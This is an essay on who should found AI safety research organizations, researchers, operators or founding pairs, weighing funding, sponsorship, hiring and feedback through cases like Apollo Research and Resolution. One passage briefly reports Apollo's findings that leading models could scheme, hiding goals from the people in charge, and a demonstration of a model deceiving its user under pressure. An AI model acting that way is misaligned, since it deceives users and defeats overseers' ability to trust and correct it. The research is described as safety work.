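# Who should found AI safety research organizations: researchers, operators, or both

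## What founding a safety research organization involves

AI safety research organizations study how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how people might prevent it. Some test new models for dangerous behaviour, some try to work out what goes on inside neural networks, and others study policy. Many are small nonprofits that depend on grants. Anyone who wants to fund or found a new one has to decide whether it should be led by a researcher who will have to learn how to run an organization, by someone who already knows how to run one but will have to rely on others for the science, or by the two together.

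Funders now face this choice often. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a hiring appeal from the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, describes dozens of philanthropists who hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, and a tiny number of advisers who can find projects for the money. Part of the advisers' job is headhunting founders. Weronika Zurek (2026) estimates in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money. Its view of what makes a good founder therefore matters a lot. In the guidance for its first open call for founders, Coefficient Giving welcomes people with any one of several strengths, including deep expertise in machine learning research, experience founding or scaling companies and nonprofits, and a record of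 spotting talent.

### The first eighteen months

Apollo Research, a London organization that tests AI models for deception, published accounts of itself at its launch in 2023, after one year and after eighteen months. Few founders publish such a record. Because Apollo's founding went well, the accounts show what the work involves but provide little evidence of how likely other founders are to succeed.

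The work starts with a research agenda, a connected set of questions and methods that the organization will pursue for several years. Apollo Research launched with a plan to break deception down into measurable parts, build tests for each, and develop tools for looking inside the model alongside them. Others find their agenda later. The founder of Formation Research recounts in *I started an AI safety research org and think these 7 things* settling on the topic of "lock-in" while brainstorming about AI-enabled oligarchies. A small grant from the training organization BlueDot then paid for eight weeks of working out what the organization should do and applying for longer-term funding. The founder later began recruiting a team for a research agenda on secret loyalties. Marius Hobbhahn, who had just founded Apollo, thought it normal to find an agenda later. In *There should be more AI safety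 orgs* (2023), Hobbhahn advised new groups without a great agenda to replicate and extend other people's work for a year or so, and to try working together for half a year before committing. Critics of that view hold that the field lacks good agendas. Either way, telling a promising question from a dead one takes research judgement, and a founder who lacks it has to rely on someone else's.

The next step is raising money. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists Manifund, a platform where a grant can come through in days, and a fund that gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. Coefficient Giving offers $200,000 to $2 million for nine to eighteen months of developing an idea and building a team, then $2 million to $20 million for a launch, and more after that. Founders used to have a harder time getting funded. In a 2023 comment on Hobbhahn's post, Ajeya Cotra, then the only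 person at Open Philanthropy working mainly on technical research grants, wrote that it set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organization than for funding the same person's PhD or career change, because seed grants often led to complications, particularly with younger and less experienced founders. By 2025 the technical team was making more than $150 million in grants a year, according to a fellowship listing by MATS, a research training programme, which includes founding new organizations among the projects fellows might take on. Raising a first grant takes both research and operational skill, because founders have to answer questions from people who know the research, write the budget and keep several applications moving at once.

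A grant needs a legal recipient, so founders can register a charity, form a company, or use the status of an existing charity, an arrangement called fiscal sponsorship. *Fiscal sponsorships for AI safety research*, by Convergence Analysis, explains that the sponsor receives and holds the money, pays salaries and expenses, files the returns, and checks that the spending serves a charitable purpose. *How to accelerate your new EA organization with fiscal sponsorship*, a guide for founders in the effective altruism movement, describes a common version in which the sponsor has ultimate control over the project's assets and liabilities, and the project's staff are legally the sponsor's employees or contractors. The fee is often 6 to 10 percent of income, or $60,000 to $100,000 on a $1 million grant. Sponsors also limit projects' freedom with rules on spending, hiring, travel, and when a project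 may leave, because a lawsuit against one project could damage all the others they sponsor. The guide was written by someone who works for a provider of these services, which makes its list of drawbacks more believable than its list of benefits.

Leaving a sponsor can take longer than planned. Apollo started under the sponsorship of the research nonprofit Rethink Priorities and planned to leave after six to twelve months. At eighteen months it had obtained nonprofit status in the United States and expected to leave in the following quarter. It announced its departure in January 2026, more than two and a half years after launch. By then its plan had changed, and it became a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purpose includes a public mission as well as profit (Apollo Research, 2026). Nearly all of this is execution, but the choice between charity and company also affects the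 research. Investors eventually expect a product, and Apollo's founders had written in 2023 that trying to maximize profit from audits or tools would create perverse incentives.

Some founders skip the legal step by building a team inside an existing organization. Andrew Draganov and Erin Robertson did so at Arcadia Impact, a London nonprofit, and describe it in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* (2026). They won a grant from the UK government's AI Security Institute by promising to hire researchers to work with the institute's own alignment team. To choose them, they paid 50 applicants about $200 each to spend four hours writing a research proposal, and graded the proposals anonymously. Draganov thinks this test and the references would have been enough to judge research ability, and that the interviews mostly showed whether a person would fit in. Hiring this way takes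 both research and operational skill, because someone has to know the research well enough to grade the proposals and someone has to pay and keep track of 50 candidates. Apollo Research avoided most of this hiring work at first because it opened with a team of eight, many of whom had already worked together.

Hiring the first non-research staff is a separate problem. *What new AI safety orgs get wrong about operations in year one*, by a nonprofit operations specialist who is new to AI safety, lists hiring order as one of four early traps, along with governance, basic administration and regular coordination. Hobbhahn worried about operations before founding Apollo, but stopped worrying once he saw how many good people wanted those jobs. Zurek's later review is more pessimistic about senior operations staff.

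Experiments on large models also need compute, which is time on the specialized chips that run them. Draganov and Robertson's team applied separately to Coefficient Giving for compute after the government grant had come through. A researcher has to estimate how much an experiment will use, but finding someone to pay for it is ordinary fundraising. Access to the models can be harder to get than chips. Apollo's founders expected that sufficiently capable models would fool any test of outward behaviour, so testers would need some access to the models' internals. For the most advanced models, only the developers can grant that access, and getting it means negotiating with them over their intellectual property.

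A new organization's first results determine whether its work continues. About five months after launching, Apollo Research (2024) built a demonstration for the UK government's AI Safety Summit in which a language model under pressure deceived its user. A year later, its researchers reported that several leading models could scheme, that is, pursue a goal while hiding it from the people in charge. According to Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024), the team had been building tests to support the argument that models were incapable of scheming. Its findings ruled out that argument as a general claim, so it began testing how much harm a scheming model could do. Dropping a line of work because of a new finding takes research judgement, but presenting that finding to a summit or a newspaper takes other skills.

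Startup funding runs down, and founders then have to raise more. Open Philanthropy followed its startup funding for Apollo with a general support grant of $2,178,700, and Apollo also earned some income from contracts with governments and AI companies. Even so, its reserves covered only nine months of spending on average. The *18-month update* lists fundraising as the one problem from the first year that the leaders had failed to solve, and reports that it "meaningfully detracted" from their technical work and management. The dispute about who should found these organizations stems from this practical problem, because somebody has to do the fundraising, and at Apollo the people doing it were also directing the research.

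### Researcher founders, operator founders and founding pairs

A researcher founder had mainly produced or directed research before founding the organization. An operator founder had mainly built or run organizations before then, handling hiring, money, management, and partnerships. A founding pair is one of each, sharing the leadership from the start.

A case's classification depends on what the founder mainly did in the five years before founding and who had the final say over the agenda, hiring and money. Doing a doctorate or leading a research team in those years counts as research, but a degree finished ten years earlier and followed by a career in management does not. If a researcher and an operator divide or share the final say over the agenda, hiring and money, they are a founding pair. If one can overrule the other in all three areas, the case falls under that person's type, however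 the two describe themselves.

Job titles are a poor guide to either fact. Hobbhahn's title at Apollo, chief executive, sounds like an operator's, yet Ryan Kidd (2025), in *AI safety undervalues founders*, lists him among successful founders who work in research-heavy roles. Apollo's launch announcement describes a starting team of eight "researchers and engineers", but one of them is the chief operating officer. A co-founder who joined to run the finances may have no say in what the organization studies. Titles can also hide a change of role. Zurek points out that when an organization cannot find a new leader, a researcher may take over management out of duty, and nobody outside will notice that the search failed.

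The Arcadia team shows how the rule works and why applying it can require information that outsiders seldom have. Robertson co-directed Arcadia and had run LASR Labs, its research training programme, for several years, which makes her an operator. Draganov was a participant in that programme when he joined the grant application, and he became both research lead and programme manager. Their backgrounds make them look like a pair, but whether they count as one depends on who would have prevailed if they had disagreed about the agenda. Under fiscal sponsorship, the sponsor formally controls the money, but the comparison concerns who decides inside the team.

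### Research organizations and their neighbours

Arguments about founders often treat organizations that do quite different work as if they were the same. Research organizations mainly produce findings. Field-building organizations, such as MATS (which Kidd helps lead), recruit, train, connect or fund people. Advocacy organizations try to change laws or public opinion, and product organizations sell tools or services.

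The answers differ by type of organization. Kidd wants many more founders and denies that a founder must have published original research, but he makes an exception for research organizations, whose founders, he writes, should often be leading papers. In a reply to Kidd, Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a nonprofit that hosts the online forum LessWrong, said he thinks even a training programme suffers when almost nobody on its staff is a strong researcher, and he gave MATS as his example. For field-building, Zurek stresses detailed knowledge of the field, its people and its priorities, which is different from both research skill and general management. For policy work, his list of useful skills starts with knowing how a political system works and includes building relations across parties, neither of which comes from publishing good research.

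A funder can learn little about who should found an interpretability lab from the success of a training programme founded by an operator. Some organizations also change what they do. Apollo was founded as a research organization and added a separate product arm in 2026, so what its leaders need now may differ from what its founders needed in the first year. Comparisons of founders should therefore be based on the work their organizations did when they were founded.

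### Why success is hard to observe

An ordinary start-up learns fairly soon whether customers will pay. A safety nonprofit has no such signal, and Coefficient Giving warns applicants that even a for-profit's revenue will not necessarily track the impact they care about. Success for either kind of organization would mean that a catastrophe never happens. Habryka argues that because there are no customers to correct a mistaken strategy, leaders need their own well-developed understanding of the problem. People who favour operators can agree that this correction is missing but reject the conclusion about leaders, since a founder could get that understanding from a partner or advisers.

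Growth can even be a misleading measure of success. Hobbhahn cites OpenAI, which received a large early grant from Open Philanthropy and became one of the biggest contributors to the race for more general AI. OpenAI is a success by start-up standards, but he lists it among the bets that did not turn out as the funder had hoped. He considers Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit that grew fairly fast and then decided to shrink, mostly a win even though it has fewer staff than OpenAI, because at worst it had trained a lot of talented researchers.

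Research also takes a long time to show its value. Apollo spent the second half of 2024 on a new method for decomposing neural networks, tried it only on toy models, and planned an early write-up for the following year. No one could have known at eighteen months whether the method would matter. Funders have to decide on renewals before they know this, so a renewed grant mostly shows that a funder was still persuaded. Because one funder supplies so much of the money, a renewal may reflect the opinion of a few people.

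No one seems to keep a register of which organizations opened and which closed. Zurek went through about three years of posts and documents on hiring and talent in the field and found no solid data on foundings. She guesses that people start somewhere in the low tens of AI safety organizations a year, that fewer survive, and that perhaps only a few have much effect. Kidd, arguing that harmful spin-offs are rare, mentions about 150 organizations that promote AI safety but doesn't say how he counted them. Neither breaks the numbers down by type of founder. Zurek also believes, again without statistics, that a significant share of the leaders of safety nonprofits are or used to be researchers. If she is right, any list of successful organizations will include many researcher founders even if operators do just as well. Correcting for that would require data on failed organizations, sorted by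 type of founder.

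## The case for researchers as founders

Without such data, people who favour researcher founders argue from how safety research goes wrong. Much of their argument comes from a November 2025 discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, a post in which Ryan Kidd argues that the field gives researchers too much status and founders too little. Kidd called the post a collection of hot takes and declared his own interest as a founder. Oliver Habryka and Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, were among those who replied.

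Nanda thinks that founding an AI safety organization well is very hard, and he generally recommends it only to people who already have some experience in the field. Unlike a junior employee, who can defer to a mentor, a founder has to keep deciding what is best on very hard questions, mostly with nobody to defer to, and often gets no clear signal after a wrong decision. Nanda also struggled to think of any organization that had gone well without at least one highly experienced and competent co-founder.

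Habryka thinks a leader's own strategic understanding matters much more in AI safety than in start-ups at Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley accelerator, because AI safety organizations have no customers to correct a mistaken strategy. He thinks people gain that understanding by working on the field's core problems, and that they should show it by writing in public, or at least spend a long time under a mentor who has it.

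Kidd told another commenter that founders in field-building, advocacy and product development might learn on the job. The commenter objected even to this, because an advocate has to know what to advocate and why. But Kidd makes an exception for research organizations, so he and his critics largely agree that strong researchers should found them.

Advocates of researcher founders argue that a safety research organization gets little feedback on whether its work is useful, so its direction depends on the judgement of whoever leads it. They add that a leader who lacks that judgement cannot make up for it by hiring someone who has it, so a researcher should lead.

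### How much feedback founders get

Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, agrees that feedback is scarce and also warns would-be founders in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that experts disagree on fundamental assumptions.

Habryka and Kidd then unintentionally demonstrated this by arguing over whether Kidd's training programme, MATS, is getting better or worse. Kidd said the bar for participants had risen with every programme. MATS had accepted 33 percent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 percent in summer 2025, and mentors' ratings, job placements and scores on a coding test had all gone up. Habryka thought it was obvious that the typical participant had got worse over the last few cohorts. He said the acceptance rate would be expected to fall if more people were competing to look good to the selectors, and he guessed that ratings had risen because more of the mentors now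 wanted little besides machine learning skill. Both men know the programme well and were looking at the same numbers, and a research organization usually has fewer numbers to go on.

Hobbhahn pointed out in 2023, however, that researchers already learn a good deal from experiments on current AI systems, and he gave model testing and interpretability as obvious examples. An experiment can show that a method fails, but not whether it would have mattered if it had worked, which founders have to judge when they decide how to spend their grants. The premise that feedback is lacking is therefore strongest for the choice of research question and weaker for the quality of the work, where a careful team will catch many of its own mistakes.

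Kidd hoped that venture capital could help sort good interpretability ideas from bad ones. A commenter answered that very few safety ideas suit venture investors, and that founders who seek venture capital will waste effort on whatever looks good to investors. Habryka feared something worse, that young founders who want to start something in "AI safety" would end up selling training environments to the big AI companies. Those founders would get plenty of feedback, but from customers who want more capable models. Kidd knew of only two such companies. Habryka replied that the business had become highly profitable only very recently and offered to bet that many more would follow.

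### Who sets the direction

If nothing external will correct a bad agenda, someone has to use their judgement to do it, but it doesn't have to be the founder, since funders also set directions. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (lukeprog, 2025), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, wrote that perhaps most activities that would improve the outcome of advanced AI have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. His team wanted recruiters who could headhunt founders for these gaps. When a funder has already chosen the problem, the founder has one less judgement to make. This helps most with projects a funder can describe in advance, like policy advice in a neglected country. But a research agenda changes with each result, and the funder isn't there every week to change it.

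An organization can also divide the judgement among several people. Resolution, a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment (how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend), plans to give a handful of research directors substantial autonomy over research, hiring and team culture. They will report to Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Resolution's founders chose this structure partly to keep the opinionated leadership they think makes small teams succeed. Everyone in that chain is a researcher, so the structure supports giving researchers the final say over a research agenda, but it isn't evidence about who should control the money.

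Habryka gave two examples of organizations whose leaders lacked this kind of understanding. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the effective altruism movement, had gone many years without a leader who had research experience, which he regretted. He also thought that a poor strategic understanding of AI had badly hurt Open Philanthropy's community-building work. Kidd replied that Open Philanthropy was a strange example of a lack of researchers, since Joe Carlsmith, Ajeya Cotra, Holden Karnofsky and others had done some of the best research on these questions there. If Kidd is right, employing good researchers is not enough, and they need to be the ones making the decisions. However, neither example is a research organization, and neither man showed that different leaders would have made better choices.

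Habryka said the best organizations had founders who also wrote a lot and who developed a good model of the problem while running them. But he added that even this "isn't a great predictor" and that he didn't know what was.

The three men also want different qualifications. Kidd asks for research strength, Nanda for experience in AI safety, and Habryka for strategic understanding. Habryka doesn't care much about additional machine learning skill. An excellent machine learning researcher who had never thought hard about catastrophic risk would meet Kidd's standard but not Nanda's or Habryka's. A funder who accepts the weak-feedback argument still has to decide which kind of judgement founders need when feedback is weak, and a list of publications is good evidence only of research strength.

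### Hiring someone with judgement

An operator who lacks research judgement may not be able to make up for it by hiring a research director, because choosing a good one already takes research judgement. Resolution's founders describe research taste as tacit knowledge that people acquire through long experience and intensive mentorship. They consider recognizing it in others a further skill, which they call meta-research taste. When a candidate for research director confidently presents a plan, an operator with neither skill has to rely on the candidate's reputation, references and manner.

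Candidates will also learn what the person hiring wants to see. Habryka made this point about grants and training places, comparing them to a used-car market where buyers can't tell good cars from bad. It applies at least as well to a founder hiring a research director. One reader asked him how anyone could identify good strategic thinking, since the criteria seemed fuzzy. That question also raises a problem for the case for researcher founders, because if nobody can say how to recognize good judgement, a funder can't reliably pick the researchers who have it either.

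Kidd offered Nanda as a counterexample. When Kidd first asked him to mentor for MATS, Nanda had relatively few papers and, as far as Kidd could tell, little mentoring experience. Kidd now counts him among the most impactful mentors and researchers in the field. So a programme leader can sometimes spot research talent before someone has a strong track record. But Kidd chose this example after it had worked out, and he has a doctorate in physics. Taking on a mentor is also less risky and easier to reverse than putting someone in charge of an organization's agenda.

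The hiring problem applies mainly to operators who keep control of the research agenda. An operator who hires a research director can still overrule or dismiss that person, and will one day have to decide whether the director's unpopular idea is brilliant or wrong. Giving the researcher the final say over the agenda avoids that decision, though the operator's first choice of partner is still a gamble. Nanda is fine with people who lack safety expertise founding organizations alongside people who have it.

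### Research standing, staff and money

Kidd thinks that great research ideas also bring in funding and inspire talented people to join. Resolution is the largest recent example. Its founders said they expected to be able to attract world-class theorists because no large organization for alignment theory existed and because of their own scientific reputation. They pointed to Irving's early role in developing reinforcement learning from human feedback, now the main technique for training chatbots to behave as people want, and to Daniel Murfet, who left a tenured post in pure mathematics to direct research at the alignment nonprofit Timaeus.

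Resolution started in June 2026 and announced its grant in the second week of July, according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that the grant took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation. The announcement also invites operators to apply for jobs, so research standing brought in the money before Resolution had finished hiring the people who would help run it. However, nearly a third of the grant is conditional. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on a combination of hiring success and computing needs.

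A still faster grant went to a researcher whose standing comes from outside AI safety. In Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of its AI safety grantmaking reports approving $10 million for an institute under Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal winner in mathematics, 12 days after the first conversation. The institute is supposed to draw top mathematicians into safety work, and Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* gives its aim as 10 to 30 mathematicians by January and 30 to 100 by September 2027. If it reaches those numbers, that will be good evidence that a founder's standing attracts staff. It will do little to support Nanda's view, because he was asking for experience in AI safety and Tsimerman's medal is for mathematics.

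Investors behave in much the same way. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites The Economist's count of 29 new laboratories, many started by star researchers, that raised $23 billion within two years. Fewer than 35 percent had released anything commercial. These are companies, some trying to build superintelligence themselves, and their investors hope for returns that no safety nonprofit can offer. Fundraising on this scale shows that founders can raise money on reputation before they have results, but not that the results will follow.

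A founder's standing may matter less for recruiting junior staff. Apollo had no long record when Hobbhahn held his first hiring round there, but he thought the applicants could have filled a handful of new organizations. An unknown founder could probably have hired good people from that pool in 2023, but could hardly have persuaded a tenured mathematician to resign.

### Learning research leadership on the job

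Hobbhahn also argues for researchers as founders, but he requires less of them. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, he accepts that leading research is hard but says that people can learn it. In 2023 he knew lots of people who had never led research but who he thought could competently run an agenda for three to ten others. He expected them to make many mistakes early on and grow into the position. Besides the replications he recommended, they could take on projects that other organizations wanted to outsource.

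He had a practical reason for setting the requirement at that level. People who learn to lead research the usual way, through years in academia or under a mentor at another organization, typically go to the big AI companies and rarely start organizations, so requiring that background would leave very few founders.

Nanda disagrees. He thinks his warning applies even to organizations that work within an existing research agenda, and most attempts to found organizations for mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's inner workings, seem doomed to him. Interpretability is his specialty and one of Hobbhahn's examples of a field with good feedback. They probably disagree about what a borrowed agenda provides. A team that repeats a published experiment finds out whether the result holds and gets practice, but it still has to decide what to try next, and everyone else working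 from the same agenda has already had the obvious ideas.

Kidd replied that Nanda is probably unusually good at predicting which interpretability groups will fail, but not infallible, and that a healthy start-up scene includes many small ventures, most of which will fail. Nanda's advice and Kidd's can both be sound, because they suit different people. If eight in ten such groups fail, a researcher with a good job offer should usually take the job, and a funder with enough money should still back several of the groups, provided little is lost when one fails. Hobbhahn believed little was lost, because many of the staff would otherwise have found no place in the field, and they could take what they had learned to another organization.

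Hobbhahn also named two fairly junior researchers whose ideas he would have funded with more than $500,000 for a year. One was Jesse Hoogland, who was applying singular learning theory (a mathematical account of how models learn) to alignment. In 2026 Hoogland and others from Timaeus joined Resolution's founding team, so Hobbhahn picked well. But Hoogland did not have to learn to direct research on his own, because Murfet was head of research at Timaeus. Apollo itself may be a better exception to Nanda's rule. When a commenter asked whether it had anyone highly experienced at the start, the only person named in reply was its chief operating officer, and the commenter found no AI safety background on that person's profile.

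### A funder's bar for new organizations

Commenting on Hobbhahn's post as a grantmaker, Cotra described a higher bar for new organizations and a worry about inexperienced founders. But she said she was very uncertain about how to seed research organizations and could imagine changing her mind on further reflection. Her hesitation was also partly due to limited staff time. Her team didn't have enough senior staff time to work out a general approach, so every such grant needed its own long investigation.

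A commenter on Kidd's post also urged caution, arguing that founders of safety organizations should be risk-averse because their organizations can do harm far beyond the size of their grants. Investors, by contrast, can lose only what they put in, so it makes sense for them to back many risky founders and wait for one huge success. Kidd doubted that most new groups could do much damage, given how much effort already goes into making AI more capable, but made exceptions for a new frontier AI company or a toxic advocacy group.

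Coefficient Giving, Cotra's former employer, has since changed its approach. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. It now considers helping to create missing organizations part of its job. A typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. In September 2026 it opened a public call for founders, the kind of open invitation that Cotra had deliberately put off. The call came with talent scouts and a bounty for successful referrals. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* describes the people it wants as entrepreneurs who pursue social good that markets won't provide.

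The published criteria don't require a minimum amount of AI safety experience. Instead, the funding comes in stages, so a founder can test an idea with a smaller first grant and ask for more after as little as three months if it is going well. Hobbhahn had proposed something similar in 2023, a starter package of $100,000 to $300,000 per person for a group of up to five, or at most $1.5 million for about a year. A small first grant partly addresses Cotra's worry, since a funder can watch an inexperienced founder at work before risking much. This works less well for research than for other projects, because a few months will show whether someone can hire and keep a schedule but seldom whether the research agenda is good.

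The biggest early bets still went to people with long track records, and Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones. It also tells applicants that some ideas would do better as a new team inside an existing organization. That may be the best option for an untested researcher, because it provides the mentor Nanda worried they would lack.

### Management skill and lost research

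Being good at research doesn't make someone good at running an organization, as Kidd says, and he suspects that people with one talent tend to lack the other. The people most alert to AI risk are often sceptical, risk-averse and drawn to theory, while the people who win over investors and launch companies are usually none of these. Hobbhahn also thought that few people have the skills both to build an organization and to steer its research. The same doubt arises in universities, where Amanda Goodall has studied whether expert leaders do better.

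Researcher founders can answer that management is easier to learn or hire for than research. Hobbhahn, drawing on what he called very limited experience, thought that good management mostly depends on whether an organization makes it a priority, and he found the standard management books a reasonable start. He also worried less than he once had about finding operations staff. Management mistakes also tend to show up sooner than research mistakes. Staff will complain within the month if nobody runs the payroll, but a team can happily work on a pointless question for years.

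This answer assumes that research judgement is slow to acquire, but Hobbhahn himself thinks that people can learn to lead research on the job. If he is right about both skills, researchers lose much of their advantage over a clever operator willing to spend a few years learning the field. The answer also understates the risk of poor management. Staff may put up with a poor manager for a long time before the best of them leave, and by then the founder may not know why.

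A researcher who helps found one organization is also unavailable to found others. Resolution's founders acknowledge that the shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is already one reason money goes unspent, and that they may make it worse by recruiting the same people. Irving and two colleagues came from the AI Security Institute's alignment team, and Murfet, Hoogland and two others came from Timaeus. Resolution does not currently plan to take on researchers who still need substantial mentorship, so it may not train replacements.

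Leading scientists, the founders whom Nanda and Habryka would prefer, give up the most when they start an organization. Hobbhahn considered the loss minimal because he was thinking mainly of people whom existing organizations had turned away. Suppose that a founder's own research is worth that of five ordinary researchers and that running an organization of 40 ends that research. The 40 would have to get about an eighth more done than they would have elsewhere to make up for the loss. Good direction could plausibly achieve that, since moving people from a useless question to a useful one increases the value of their work by far more than an eighth, but a founder who spends most of the week raising money will not give much direction.

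The work a researcher would otherwise do also matters. Coefficient Giving believes that many people now working at the leading AI companies could have more impact by starting their own projects. Kidd faced a similar but milder choice. BlueDot Impact's podcast interview *Why AI Safety Needs Founders* describes how he decided that he would do more good by building infrastructure than by publishing papers. His choice was easier than Irving's because he was a quantum physicist with no alignment research programme to abandon.

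### Selection on credentials

Kidd lists eight successful founders in research-heavy roles, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research and Beth Barnes of the model-testing organization METR. Nanda could take the list as evidence that research experience helps. Kidd took it as a sign of skewed incentives, because status, pay and access to advisers in AI safety so often go to researchers. He also complained that Open Philanthropy's calls for proposals, though technically open to new organizations, featured individual contributors more prominently. If funders and advisers prefer research credentials, researchers will fill the list of successes whether or not they are better at founding.

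A hypothetical example shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose 200 researchers and 40 operators want to found organizations, funders back 20 percent of the researchers and 5 percent of the operators, and half of all funded organizations succeed. Then 20 researchers and one operator would have founded successful organizations. People would struggle to think of a successful operator founder, as Nanda did, even though funded operators succeeded at the same rate as funded researchers. Nanda's observation is also incomplete because he didn't say how many organizations with a highly experienced co-founder had failed.

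Selection of this kind increases the number of researchers among successful founders, but it doesn't necessarily raise their success rate. If funders hold operators to a stricter standard, the few they fund should be unusually capable and do better than the average funded researcher. Researchers would have a higher success rate, without being better founders, if funding itself produces some of the success or if observers count further funding as success. Both are likely in AI safety. An organization that starts with $160 million can pay for staff and computing power that one with $500,000 can't, whoever founded it. And when the value of research is hard to observe, people judge organizations by their grants, headcount and famous names instead.

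It is harder to tell how much funders select on credentials. In twelve days, a funder can check a mathematician's reputation but probably can't test a plan for an institute. NDTV Profit's *Ex-Googlers Are Planning AI-Human Hybrid To Prevent Rogue Models* describes another new nonprofit, Sampura Research, whose two founders came from Google and had raised $6.5 million, with $4.2 million more pledged. Because these cases were all funded, they don't show how many operators applied and were rejected. Coefficient Giving's new call is open to operators as well as researchers. If Coefficient Giving recorded each applicant's background and tracked both the people it funded and those it rejected, it could begin to separate the effect of research judgement from the effect of reputation.

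## The case for operators as founders

Funders who choose founders for their research credentials may be turning away people who would have run good organizations. This concern can support the weak claim that funders and incubators should weigh operating experience as heavily as research experience when they choose founders. It can also support the stronger claim that an operator should found the organization, hire a research lead, and keep the final say over both the research agenda and the money.

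Hardly anyone defends the strong claim for research organizations, and even Kidd doesn't. In the discussion under *AI safety undervalues founders*, he pointed out that the leaders of large research nonprofits such as RAND and the Santa Fe Institute have usually spent some of their careers in research, but not most. Some of them would therefore count as operators, but running an institute with an established research staff is a different job from founding one. Another commenter guessed that people with very little research background could build some useful organizations, such as in biosecurity, but conceded that people with a strong understanding of research had built the most influential AI safety organizations so far.

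### Halcyon Futures

Halcyon Futures, a San Francisco nonprofit that also runs a venture fund, comes closest to putting the strong case for operators as founders into practice. Mike McCormick, who founded it in 2023, was previously a partner at a venture capital firm managing more than $1 billion. MATS's mentor page, *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)*, also says that Matican has worked in venture capital, start-up marketing and technology journalism. In a description reproduced in Founder Lodge's *Halcyon Futures*, Halcyon says it challenges "accomplished leaders" to work on the problems that come with advanced AI. According to Granted AI, a directory of grants, those leaders come from business, policy and academia, and Halcyon offers them seed funding, introductions to co-founders, board members and operational support.

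Halcyon starts with a person who has already led something, then helps them find a project and partners. Resolution's founders instead started with the research and recruited operators afterwards.

McCormick says that in its first two years Halcyon helped launch more than 20 organizations and companies, which went on to raise over $300 million. He doesn't say how many of their founders were operators, and the leaders from academia may well be researchers. "Helped" could also mean anything from a large grant to an introduction. Kidd was particularly excited by Halcyon's part in launching seven organizations, including the interpretability labs Goodfire and Transluce and the security company Lucid Computing. Habryka said he was excited about two of the seven, quite negative about one, and neutral or confused about the others. He offered to bet on how they would look in five years, judged by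 a small panel of trusted outsiders.

Even Halcyon doesn't seem to expect operators to manage without specialists, since it introduces them to co-founders. It also seeks trainees through MATS to build products and organizations, and it wants them to have strong technical skills and expertise in AI safety, biosecurity or cybersecurity. Halcyon may ask something different of an experienced executive, but its practice fits the claim that operators can found organizations with specialists better than the claim that they can do so without them.

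### Management as a separate skill

The first argument for operators is that people can advance in research without learning to run an organization. A doctoral student gets ahead by writing good papers and a trainee in a safety programme by impressing a mentor, and neither has to fire anyone or keep to a payroll budget. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek argues that a great researcher is quite unlikely to also be a great leader, and may not be good at strategy either. Most companies and political parties have many people competing to lead, but the rewards Kidd complained about draw newcomers to AI safety into research instead.

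In 2026 two professionals who were trying to move into AI safety collected accounts of what happens when researchers do operations work. They approached about 20 organizations and got seven interviews and one written answer, mostly from field-building and governance groups. One interviewee described operations teams with no operations background that made decisions the way researchers would, and whose work then needed correcting. Another had seen researchers who became managers learn people management from outside courses and AI tools. Someone else had worked at a six-year-old organization with no record of how it had made past decisions, and had to reconstruct this by tracking down former staff.

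These accounts show that weak management does harm, but not how common it is or whether the organizations had researcher founders. The two interviewers were also looking for this kind of work themselves and had started out believing that the field needed a fellowship for people like them, a bias they disclosed.

A leader at Redwood Research gave better evidence, because it went against the speaker's own interest. Replying to Kidd, the leader argued that the chief executive of an organization whose product is research should spend a lot of time thinking about research, but admitted to being more motivated to do new intellectual work than was best for Redwood. An operator would be less tempted to do that. Another commenter thought operators would face a different temptation, arguing that founders who see their job as marshalling people will tend to work on whatever their funders and the big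 AI companies already want, because those are the reactions they hear. The same commenter was more hopeful about research-minded founders who start an organization because they see work that needs doing and can't do it all alone.

The claim that research and management are separate skills also weakens the case for operators. Suppose one person in ten would make a good manager, one in ten has good research judgement, and the two are unrelated. A funder who selects for only one of these skills will get nine founders who are poor at the other for every one who is good at it. If people with one skill are less likely to have the other, as Kidd suspects, the ratio will be even worse. So it matters a great deal which skill founders can learn faster after they start.

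### How fast an operator can learn the field

Several people interviewed in 2026 thought operators could learn what they lacked faster than researchers could. They were talking about generalists, the field's word for people suited to operations, programme management or leadership rather than research. For most generalist roles, they said, a competent senior professional can gain a working knowledge of AI safety in weeks, whereas the judgement and outside relationships that senior roles require take years or even decades to build. According to one interviewee, a senior professional hired to deal with outside institutions had no AI safety experience but knew enough within weeks, and went on to make the organization much more efficient.

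A former head of AI Safety ANZ, a small field-building group, didn't believe anyone could learn so quickly without a great deal of individual mentoring, which hardly anybody provides, and suspected that people who say otherwise have low standards. Newcomers can reduce the field's rival worldviews to a few bullet points and think they understand them, a mistake the former head admitted making. An accountant may never need to know more than that. But an organization that hires a manager with so little understanding of strategy has to limit how far that person can be promoted, and it can't do this with a founder, who starts in the top job.

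Zurek's own experience also suggests a longer timetable. Zurek came to AI safety from organizing an effective altruism community, about as close a background as an outsider can have, and still took a long time to reach useful field-building work. A fellowship helped by providing six months of full-time learning with a mentor. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek writes that field-building decisions need a lot of tacit knowledge, which people can't bring from another field or get from a reading group.

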